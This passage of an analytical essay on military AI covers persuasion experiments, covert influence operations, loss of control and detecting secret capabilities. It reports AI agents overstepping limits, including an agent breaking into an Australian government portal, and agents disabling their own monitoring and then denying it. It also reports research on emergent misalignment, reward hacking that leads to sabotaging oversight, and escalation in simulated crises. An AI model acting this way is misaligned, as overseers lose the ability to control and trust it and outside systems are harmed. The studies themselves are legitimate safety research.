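The best-documented American campaign began before modern chatbots existed. From spring 2020 to mid-2021, the US military used fake accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines and other medical aid, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). In the Philippines, the accounts posed as local people. In Central Asia and the Middle East, they exploited Muslims' fears that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. At least six senior US diplomats objected, but a secret order signed in 2019 allowed commanders to go ahead without the State Department's approval.

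On X, Reuters found at least 300 of the accounts aimed at the Philippines. Facebook staff easily identified the military's accounts on their service and warned the Pentagon in summer 2020, but the campaign continued into 2021. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters couldn't determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. Vaccination was very low in the Philippines in June 2021, but many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier.

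This campaign is strong evidence that the United States was willing to deceive foreign civilians, even during a pandemic. But Facebook caught the accounts easily, so the campaign doesn't show much skill.

US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's elite forces, has since looked for better tools. The Intercept (2023) described contracting documents that included plans for deepfake videos and for hacking internet-connected devices to gauge how susceptible foreign populations were to propaganda. In a later wish list, reported in *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025), the command sought AI agents with specialised roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". It hoped to buy the technology on the list within five to seven years. A spokesperson said that humans would oversee any AI and that the operations don't target Americans.

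It isn't publicly known whether the command has bought such a system. In August 2026, a special operations leader warned that other people's AI could threaten future operations and make a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

### What makes AI persuasive

The largest civilian experiments provide a way to judge what a military would need. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss topics from a set of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings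 with a control group's.

The table shows how much each change added to the models' effect.

| Change | Extra shift in attitudes |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 points |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion predictor, for open-weight models | 2.3 points |
| The same predictor, for companies' finished models | 0.6 points |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
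| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained the predictor on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how people's opinions had changed. During a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the predictor chose the most promising. With the predictor, a model with only 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference to their persuasiveness.

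*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) asked whether propagandists would do better with specialised models than with general ones. As in medicine and cybersecurity, specialisation helped a small model catch up with larger ones, but the biggest gain in the table came from OpenAI's update to a general model. A state would have no obvious advantage in this kind of training, because the data came from an online survey service that anyone with enough money could use, and Hackenburg and colleagues have published their methods and code.

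Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive options would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The number of factual claims mattered more than the falsehoods, which don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

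Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss newer experiments in which chatbots also changed voters' preferences between candidates. In one, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. Lin and Rand had also worked with Hackenburg, so an independent team still needs to repeat the result.

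Participants in these experiments were paid. Suppose a covert operation reaches a million people, but only 1% of them talk to its personas for nine minutes. If the conversations shift their attitudes by 10 points, and 40% of that effect remains after a month, as in one follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift across the million people after a month is 0.04 points. Keeping people in a conversation may be harder than persuading those who stay.

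### Who leads at each stage

| Stage | Who is probably ahead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | AI companies, with most others close behind | Good models are easy to rent or download |
| Choosing targets | Platforms and advertisers for large groups, states for a few important people | Platforms record what millions of people do, while states can intercept calls and hack phones |
| Distributing content | Platforms overall, states for covert distribution | States own broadcasters and can pay for front organisations |
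| Measuring the effect | Platforms and academic researchers | They can compare people who saw a message with similar people who didn't |

Even cheap models are good enough for much propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russia-linked news site that began using generative AI. The site then published more, and readers in a survey experiment found its articles about as persuasive as before. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) also found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger. Researchers had expected AI to make the campaigns more sophisticated too, but the paper did not find this.

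Secret data would probably do little to improve the wording of a state's messages, since personal data added less than half a point in the experiments. It could help much more in choosing whom to approach. An intelligence agency that has read a general's messages may know about a gambling debt or a grudge against a minister, which could matter more than any argument. Few militaries can match platforms' data on ordinary people, though they can buy some of it or pay for targeted advertisements.

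Some private companies are also willing to deceive people. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, apparently for paying clients.

Measuring a campaign's effect is the hardest stage for a covert operator. Suppose a campaign moves opinion by half a point on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the operator would have to survey about 56,000 people who saw the campaign and 56,000 who didn't. Large platforms sell advertisers similar tests, but a military that is hiding its involvement can't easily ask for one. It may have to guess at the effect from likes and views.

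Those counts can be worthless when the views are fake. Anthropic also found a Turkish company using Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician's posts would get. An operator who trained a model on such numbers would teach it to attract views from the company's own bots rather than from people.

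### Evidence of real effects

Researchers often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one of them probably run by a private firm working for provincial governments. OpenAI rated both Category One. Anthropic's report covers nine operations. Most of their content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the operations that reached the most real people did so through state media, including radio and television.

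The Russian campaign in Latin America was an exception. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But AI seems to have had only a supporting role. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and also for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of the material the campaign's front organisation published. A separate Iranian operation used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, some in outlets with large audiences, but its social media comments got little attention.

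The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it. The best evidence on belief is a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, which compared Americans' exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election with changes in their attitudes and voting, and found no meaningful relationship. Exposure was heavily concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom presumably needed no persuading. The study predates AI personas that can hold a conversation, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats the effect of AI campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

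The most successful operations may go undetected. AI companies can see only what happens on their own services, and OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign stayed out of the news for about three years after it ended. But Facebook had noticed it within months, so an operation can remain secret from the public without being skilful or effective.

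The objection is weaker for campaigns meant to change the views of a whole country, because millions of people, including journalists and rival governments, would see the content of a successful campaign. It's stronger for small operations, because a persona that befriends three officials in a defence ministry could influence an important decision without producing any public posts for a platform to count. The messages a state intercepts would also be most useful in small operations, so if any state has a lead in AI persuasion, that lead is more likely to be in persuading a few chosen people than in changing public opinion.

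## Loss of control, or only misuse and escalation

Most of the harms described so far require someone to misuse an AI system or trust it too much. In a loss of control, the system itself would act against its operators' intentions in ways they couldn't readily correct or stop. There is a simple argument that narrow military leads have no bearing on this risk.

To escape its operators' control and stay out of it, an AI system would have to plan over many steps and know something about its own situation, such as who runs it and what they can see. It would also need some way to resist correction, such as hiding what it had done or copying itself to another computer. An object detector can do none of this, because it only turns an image into boxes and confidence scores. A learning jammer adapts, but only in how it transmits. Better performance at these tasks doesn't add the missing abilities.

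Khlaaf and Myers West, who hold the over-trust view, think even raising the subject of loss of control does damage. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used speculative existential risks to set their own standards for military AI, in place of ordinary safety engineering. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show that loss of control can't happen.

The argument that narrow AI poses risks of misuse and escalation, but not loss of control, holds for a detector or a jammer by itself. But militaries are connecting such systems to general models, training general models on narrow tasks, and running fast systems against each other in secret, and the argument doesn't cover these cases.

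### General agents with narrow tools

A language model in command software can call a detector, read the result and draft a strike request. The general model plans, while the narrow tools give it information and let it act. The risk of losing control therefore depends on the agent together with its permissions, meaning everything it can read, change or send without a person's approval.

A rough formula shows where a narrow lead comes in:

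expected harm = number of tasks × chance of overstepping per task × average harm when it happens.

Giving an AI agent access to secret exploits can make it far more harmful when it exceeds its instructions, even if it does so no more often. Suppose an agency gives an agent 50,000 tasks a year, and the agent exceeds its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks, or five times a year. An agent that can only edit documents would spoil five reports, but one that can use the agency's exploits could carry out five break-ins that nobody ordered, perhaps into the networks of a nuclear-armed state. Requiring a person to read and approve each request for an intrusion would remove much of the danger.

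Company agents did overstep in 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or set up a way to return.

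In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. No military was involved, and the task was routine office research. But the agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, and military customers also ask for models with fewer restrictions.

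Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. The agent acted against its operators' intentions, and they couldn't correct its behavior because they hadn't noticed it. But they could have switched the agent off at any moment, so it never escaped human control in the stricter sense that the *International AI Safety Report* uses.

The breach was one of many incidents. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers OpenAI's first reports under a new disclosure framework, including one about an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient". By 16 October the total had reached 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical".

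Two cases that OpenAI disclosed a few days later bear more directly on the argument, because they involved resistance to oversight. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring, and that one then denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agents were doing internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't count the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). An agent can weaken its monitoring just to finish a job, without trying to escape, and its operators will still see less of what it does.

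All these agents were general, so the incidents support a limited version of this reply to the simple argument: a narrow lead can make loss of control more harmful once a general agent has the tool, but the risk starts with the general agent.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can also change how a general model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, it also gave malicious or harmful answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested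 that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

One of their control experiments is especially relevant to militaries. They trained another copy on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the effect seemed to depend on the model secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

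Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the result and got a stronger one by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then compared the model before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they linked to "toxic" characters, had become much more active. Increasing its activity made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. On this account, the bad examples bring out a malicious character that the model had already learned from its earlier training text.

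The effect has limits. Good advice on the same subjects caused no misalignment, and data written by people rather than generated by a model had little effect. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varies a lot from question to question and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to prevent it and found that mixing carefully chosen general examples into the training data worked best overall.

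The effect can also be larger than in the original experiment. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to 21–24%.

Most military training data differs from Betley's. A model trained on artillery manuals helps its user do something violent, but openly and at the user's request, like the copy trained for the security class. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test built on military doctrine, counts answers about lawful military conduct as correct and any refusal as a failure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none of its questions, so some general models already handle this material as ordinary knowledge.

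FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, edited out the internal pattern that made a military model refuse. Its answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. These figures don't measure how the model behaves in general. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and found problems in a few narrow areas but no broad misalignment. However, when they used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad answers, the models without safety training became much more misaligned than those with it. A military model that refuses nothing may therefore be more likely to become misaligned if something else in its training goes wrong.

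Training data for covert work would most closely resemble Betley's. An agency might train a model to write friendly messages that deceive their readers, or code with a hidden backdoor. But the model would be deceiving a target on its user's behalf, not deceiving the user, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether that difference is enough to prevent broader misalignment. An agency could find out cheaply by fine-tuning separate copies of one model on doctrine, exploits and covert propaganda, then asking each copy the same unrelated questions.

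A model that gives nasty answers to a fifth of questions is also far from planning an escape. Wang and colleagues found something closer to that danger when they trained a model on real coding tasks where it could cheat to get its reward. The model didn't become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Militaries have similar incentives to reward a model for improving a measure it could raise by cheating, such as targets found per hour.

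### Accidents between fast automated systems

Simple systems can escape human control for a few seconds without planning anything. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men on board. An American F-16 later fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Both systems had worked roughly as designed, with the Patriot treating the plane as a possible threat and the plane's warning equipment then doing the same for the Patriot. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist.

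A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 happened faster and involved many more systems. A US investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official investigation, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts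 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% during the day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Prosecutors later charged a trader in London with adding to the pressure by placing fake orders, so the programs weren't the only cause.

Weapons could get into a similar loop. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a border robot that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Suppose there is one on each side of a border, and each answers with 1.2 times the fire it receives. After ten exchanges, which might take ten seconds, the shooting is about six times as heavy. If each answers with 0.8 times what it receives, the shooting falls by about 90% over the same ten exchanges. Neither army could predict which would happen by testing only its own robot, because the result depends on both.

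People who call such events loss of control focus on the operators, who couldn't stop the system in time from doing something nobody wanted. Those who prefer "accident" point out that the software had no aims and didn't resist correction. Once the Army knew about the Patriot's faults, it could change the settings. The definition used here allows both readings because it doesn't set a time limit for "readily".

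The choice of word matters because the remedies differ. In 2010 the exchange's safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Slower reactions, pauses and stricter limits on automatic fire work against accidents, but they might not work against an agent that could anticipate them. Two armies also have nothing like an exchange that can stop both sides at once, so an accident between their systems is more likely to escalate than to be paused.

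### Secrecy and slow discovery

Secret systems have fewer users and outside testers, so their faults can take longer to appear. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses. In a public model with a million uses a day, it would occur about 100 times a day, and some of the people who saw it would post about it. In a classified version with 200 uses a day, it would occur about once every 50 days, and the person who saw it might not be allowed to discuss it with the model's developers.

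Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the rush to give general models military roles encourages premature deployment, especially in closed or classified settings, though they warn of this only briefly and don't measure it. They criticize the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons more firmly. It requires a fresh review after a "substantial" update but doesn't define "substantial" or specify how often to retest a model that keeps learning.

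The Medicare breach gives some idea of the delays, although OpenAI isn't a secret agency. Its security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency dealt with the email, and the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. If an intelligence agency's AI agent had done the same to a foreign government, the agency would have had strong reasons never to report it. The Pentagon was still withholding its investigators' findings on the Minab school strike in late November, even though that disaster was already known.

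Secrecy has some safety benefits too. An agent on a network with no link to the internet can't reach public websites. This protection is weakest in hacking, because hacking tools are meant to reach foreign networks. Agencies also have their own testers, who may know more about the system's purpose than any outsider.

Secrecy adds to the risk of loss of control mainly where general agents are already in use. It can delay the discovery of faults. In a narrow system such as a target detector, that delay means more mistaken strikes, but it doesn't give the system any ability to resist correction. A general agent would have longer to act against its operators' wishes.

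### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied how general models behave when they make decisions in a conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a language model run eight imaginary nations, and tested five models this way. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Those models are now very old, and the scenarios were simple.

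Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move and then secretly chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at once. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level move more extreme.

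At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever made even a minimal concession. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated moves that were already extreme. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every appearance where the scenario set a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one.

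The rules of the game make these numbers less alarming. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a big enough gain wins the game. All-out nuclear war ends the game in mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn, so using nuclear weapons is often a good move. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game where nobody can die.

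Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions and that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios they came with. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

Critics might also say that the Cold War setting primed the models to act out a familiar story. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, and kept their styles when they switched sides. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting determined their choices, but it doesn't address the scoring rules, which all three models shared.

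Leaders might ask language models for advice in a crisis, and a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests could then recommend something extreme because someone mentioned a deadline. This risk of escalation is a more realistic worry than language models launching nuclear weapons themselves, which Payne doesn't suggest anyone plans to allow.

The simulations are much weaker evidence about loss of control. The models often deceived their opponents, and their actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time, but the game invited them to bluff. A model that launches nuclear weapons in a game about nuclear war is still playing the part its operator gave it. The company incidents of 2026 are better evidence than any of the simulated wars, even though they did far less damage than those wars would have done, because an agent that breaks into a government portal while researching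 medical spending is acting outside the role its operator gave it.

### Ratings by domain

The ratings below are judgements about systems in use or likely soon after late 2026, and they compare the domains with one another.

| Domain | Misuse | Escalation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Medium: a government could use it to track protesters | Medium: a wrong label could lead to a strike on a rival's forces | Very low: a detector can't plan or resist correction |
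| General models trained on classified data | High: they combine secret files with fewer refusals | Medium: leaders may follow extreme advice in a crisis | Medium: they can plan, and narrow training can have broad effects |
| Targeting systems connected to weapons | High: they speed up unlawful strikes as well as lawful ones | High: people have less time to catch mistakes | Low while people approve each strike, higher if general agents can act without approval |
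| Electronic warfare | Medium: a government could cut off its opponents' phones | High: jamming an early-warning radar can look like the start of an attack | Low: a jammer learns during use but controls only its own signals |
| Signals intelligence and codebreaking | High: it makes mass surveillance cheaper | Low: listening is usually quiet and does no physical damage | Low for software that sorts calls, medium for general models that can break codes and also act as agents |
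| Offensive cyber operations | High: the same tools work on hospitals and banks | High: a victim may mistake spying for preparation for an attack | Highest of the seven: general agents do much of the work and could hide or copy themselves in networks |
| Influence operations | High: deceiving civilians is often the purpose | Medium: a convincing fake could mislead leaders in a crisis | Low to medium: agents that run fake accounts can plan and deceive, but usually have little access to other systems |

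## How outsiders could detect a classified lead

An agency with a lead in jamming or hacking would have good reasons to hide it, so a lack of public evidence could mean either that no lead exists or that the agency keeps secrets well. The history of cryptography offers some guidance, because a few secret advances in that field later became public.

### Secret leads that came out

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and decrypts those messages with a matching key that they keep private. Most secure websites now depend on it. James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ proved in January 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that a colleague, Clifford Cocks, found a practical method in November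 1973, essentially the one now called RSA.

Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, publicly proposed the same idea in June 1976. In a classified paper that July, Ellis judged that they knew little about how to make it work. They worked it out a month later, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. By October an NSA official was reporting that the secret was out. GCHQ did not publicly disclose that it had been first until December 1997.

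The next case involved a company as well as an agency. Around 1974, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US standard in 1977. Its designers already knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. A cipher like DES repeatedly mixes the message with bits of a secret key. An attacker who encrypts two messages, *a* and *b*, with the same key bits, *k*, can compare the results:

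(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages through much of the cipher without knowing the key. After enough pairs, patterns in the output reveal the key.

IBM chose DES's internal tables to resist differential cryptanalysis but didn't explain the choice. Coppersmith, who helped design DES, says in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM stayed silent after discussions with the NSA, because an explanation would have revealed the technique and weakened America's advantage over other countries. He confirmed this only after other researchers had published the attack. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly told the US government about weaknesses in current encryption but withheld their methods.

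Outsiders learned of the last case through Flame, spyware that infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. Researchers announced its discovery in May 2012. Flame exploited MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. If an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint, a digital signature on one is also valid for the other. Flame's makers got a Microsoft licensing system to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then copied the signature to a second certificate that let Flame pass as a Windows update.

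Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, examined the certificate with new forensic software and found that the attackers had used an unpublished method. His team had released the code for a similar attack in June 2009. The attackers seem to have used their method in February 2010, and CWI thinks they may have been developing it before the team's release.

| Secret | Insiders had it by | Outsiders had it by | Time between | What ended the secret advantage | When outsiders learned of it |
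|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | Independent rediscovery | 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | Independent rediscovery | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | Independent rediscovery | 1994 |
| Flame's MD5 method | February 2010 or earlier | June 2012 | At least 2.3 years | Forensic analysis | 2012 |

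Flame is a doubtful example of a lead, because academics could already do what its secret method did with less computing. Stevens at first said that the method required "world-class cryptanalysis", but he and Fillinger later found no sign of superior techniques. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, they reconstructed much of the attack from the single surviving certificate. Their closest fit needed about 27 times as much computing as the best published attack.

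These cases probably understate how long secret leads last, because outsiders can count only the ones they have learned about. Ellis writes that agencies normally release such secrets only when further secrecy would bring no benefit. If an agency made a discovery in 1990 and nobody else has made it since, its lead has lasted 36 years and is missing from the table. The table also leaves out secret projects that failed, so it can't show how often secret research produces a lead.

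Even the agencies couldn't be sure they were ahead of everyone, since the Soviet Union, for instance, could have made the same discoveries and kept them secret too. In 1979 an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, wrote of ideas once known "(as we suppose) only to us". The secret researchers also weren't ahead on everything. Ellis admits they hadn't anticipated a family of public-key systems based on the "knapsack problem", though those systems turned out to be weak.

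Rediscovery ended the leads in public-key cryptography, but outsiders didn't learn that anyone had been ahead until two decades later.

### Looking for signs before a lead is used

Public budgets show where a military is spending heavily. Kraus reports that the Pentagon's latest request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. But these totals are too broad to show whether one ship detector outperforms another. Contracts are more specific, but a contract is only evidence that someone persuaded an official to buy a system, and the system may not work. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* describes how retired generals and defence officials helped a company called Rhombus sell its tools to the military, although its sales claims weren't always accurate.

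Job advertisements can give earlier clues. If an air force suddenly advertised for thirty radar engineers who knew reinforcement learning, it would probably be trying to build a jammer that learns. But advertisements reveal more about what an organization wants to build than about what it has built. Outsiders know that the NSA employs many mathematicians, for example, but can infer little from that about which codes they have broken. A contractor can also leave the sensitive part of a job out of the advertisement and discuss it at the interview.

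Patent applications, such as the one a Chinese institute filed for training a military model on intercepted signals, have the same weakness. The US government can also order an inventor to keep a sensitive application secret, so the most important ones may never be published.

A sudden silence in scientific journals is sometimes a better clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and correctly warned Stalin that the United States was probably building a bomb. But outsiders can also misread silence. When IBM wouldn't explain the design of DES, many people suspected a hidden weakness, or "trap door", but Coppersmith says the silence concealed strengths.

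Silence is even harder to interpret in AI, because companies also withhold research to protect their profits. Projects may also go unreported because they failed. The lack of any public account of DARPA's planned 2018 flight test of a radar jammer could mean that the jammer worked, that it didn't, or that the flight never happened.

Chip purchases and power use would be useful signs if a state tried to train its own frontier model, which takes a huge data centre that uses a lot of electricity and that satellites can photograph. But most of the narrow systems in which a state might have a lead would need far less computing. Fine-tuning a small model takes few chips, and an agency can rent secure computers from a cloud company that already owns thousands.

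Flame illustrates how little computing an important secret can require. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that each attempt at its MD5 attack took about 40,000 hours on one processor core. Around 560 cores could complete an attempt in three days, which is within the means of a university research group. The extra electricity would have been too small for anyone to notice in an intelligence agency's total use.

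### Evidence left by use

Captured weapons and malware are the most convincing evidence because investigators can examine them directly. A wrecked drone may still contain its software, and investigators reconstructed much of a secret attack from a single certificate from the Flame malware.

Investigators can even learn about an attacker's limits this way. An anonymous reviewer of Fillinger and Stevens's study pointed out that a state with enough computers could have found matching fingerprints by brute force, using almost 50,000 times as much computing as the reconstructed attack. Flame's makers spent expert time on a cleverer method, so they may not have had that many computers. But Fillinger and Stevens add that free public tools might also have worked, so the makers' choice is hard to explain and doesn't prove much about their resources.

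The main weakness of such evidence is that it shows only the capabilities a state was willing to risk exposing. An attacker who expects investigators to recover the malware can use ordinary methods and save the best ones. Some capabilities also leave little evidence. A jammer's signal is lost unless someone records it, and a spy agency that decrypts copied messages leaves no trace on the victim's computers.

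### Project Maven as a test case

Reporters can learn about a secret programme without captured equipment or a large leak of documents, as Project Maven shows. Its budget is classified. Since shortly after Google employees protested against it in 2018, it has been exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on access to government records. Katrina Manson still reconstructed its history from more than 200 interviews, according to the publisher's page for her book *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton, 2026).

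Manson's reporting took years. Manson told Hendrix that the 18th Airborne Corps gave an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System in about 2023. After a magazine article about it appeared, people encouraged Manson to find Drew Cukor, who had run the project. Cukor took a long time to agree to speak on the record, and the two then talked every Friday for a year.

Interviews can show that official statements were wrong. In Maven's early days, people said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson found that targeting had been the intention. Interviews can also mislead, and Kraus wonders whether sources sometimes gave Manson a curated view, since leaders of military projects usually try to control what people learn about the work. The book's many embarrassing stories, such as troops in Somalia disconnecting the useless software, suggest that any curation was far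 from complete.

People with secrets can also deflect questions. In 1982, 15 years before GCHQ's announcement, Diffie had heard enough to ask Ellis directly how he had invented public-key cryptography. According to a classified memo that Bomgardner describes, Diffie took Ellis to a pub, but Ellis would not confirm the invention. He denied being a cryptographer and told Diffie, "that is what you did".

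Secrecy by itself is poor evidence of a lead, because a government may be hiding an embarrassment or avoiding another protest. Maven had a secret budget and an exemption from records requests, but according to the interviews, its early detections were wrong more than half the time. The interviews included no direct comparison of Maven's detectors with civilian ones.

### Records requests and court cases

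The Intercept had more success obtaining documents through its lawsuit over the Pentagon's AI contracts, brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The original contracts dated from July 2025 and were worth up to $200 million each, The Intercept reports. It published them about 14 months later, whereas Manson's book appeared almost nine years after Maven began. A lawsuit that fast could reveal a two-year lead before it ended, but a six-month lead would be over before either method revealed it.

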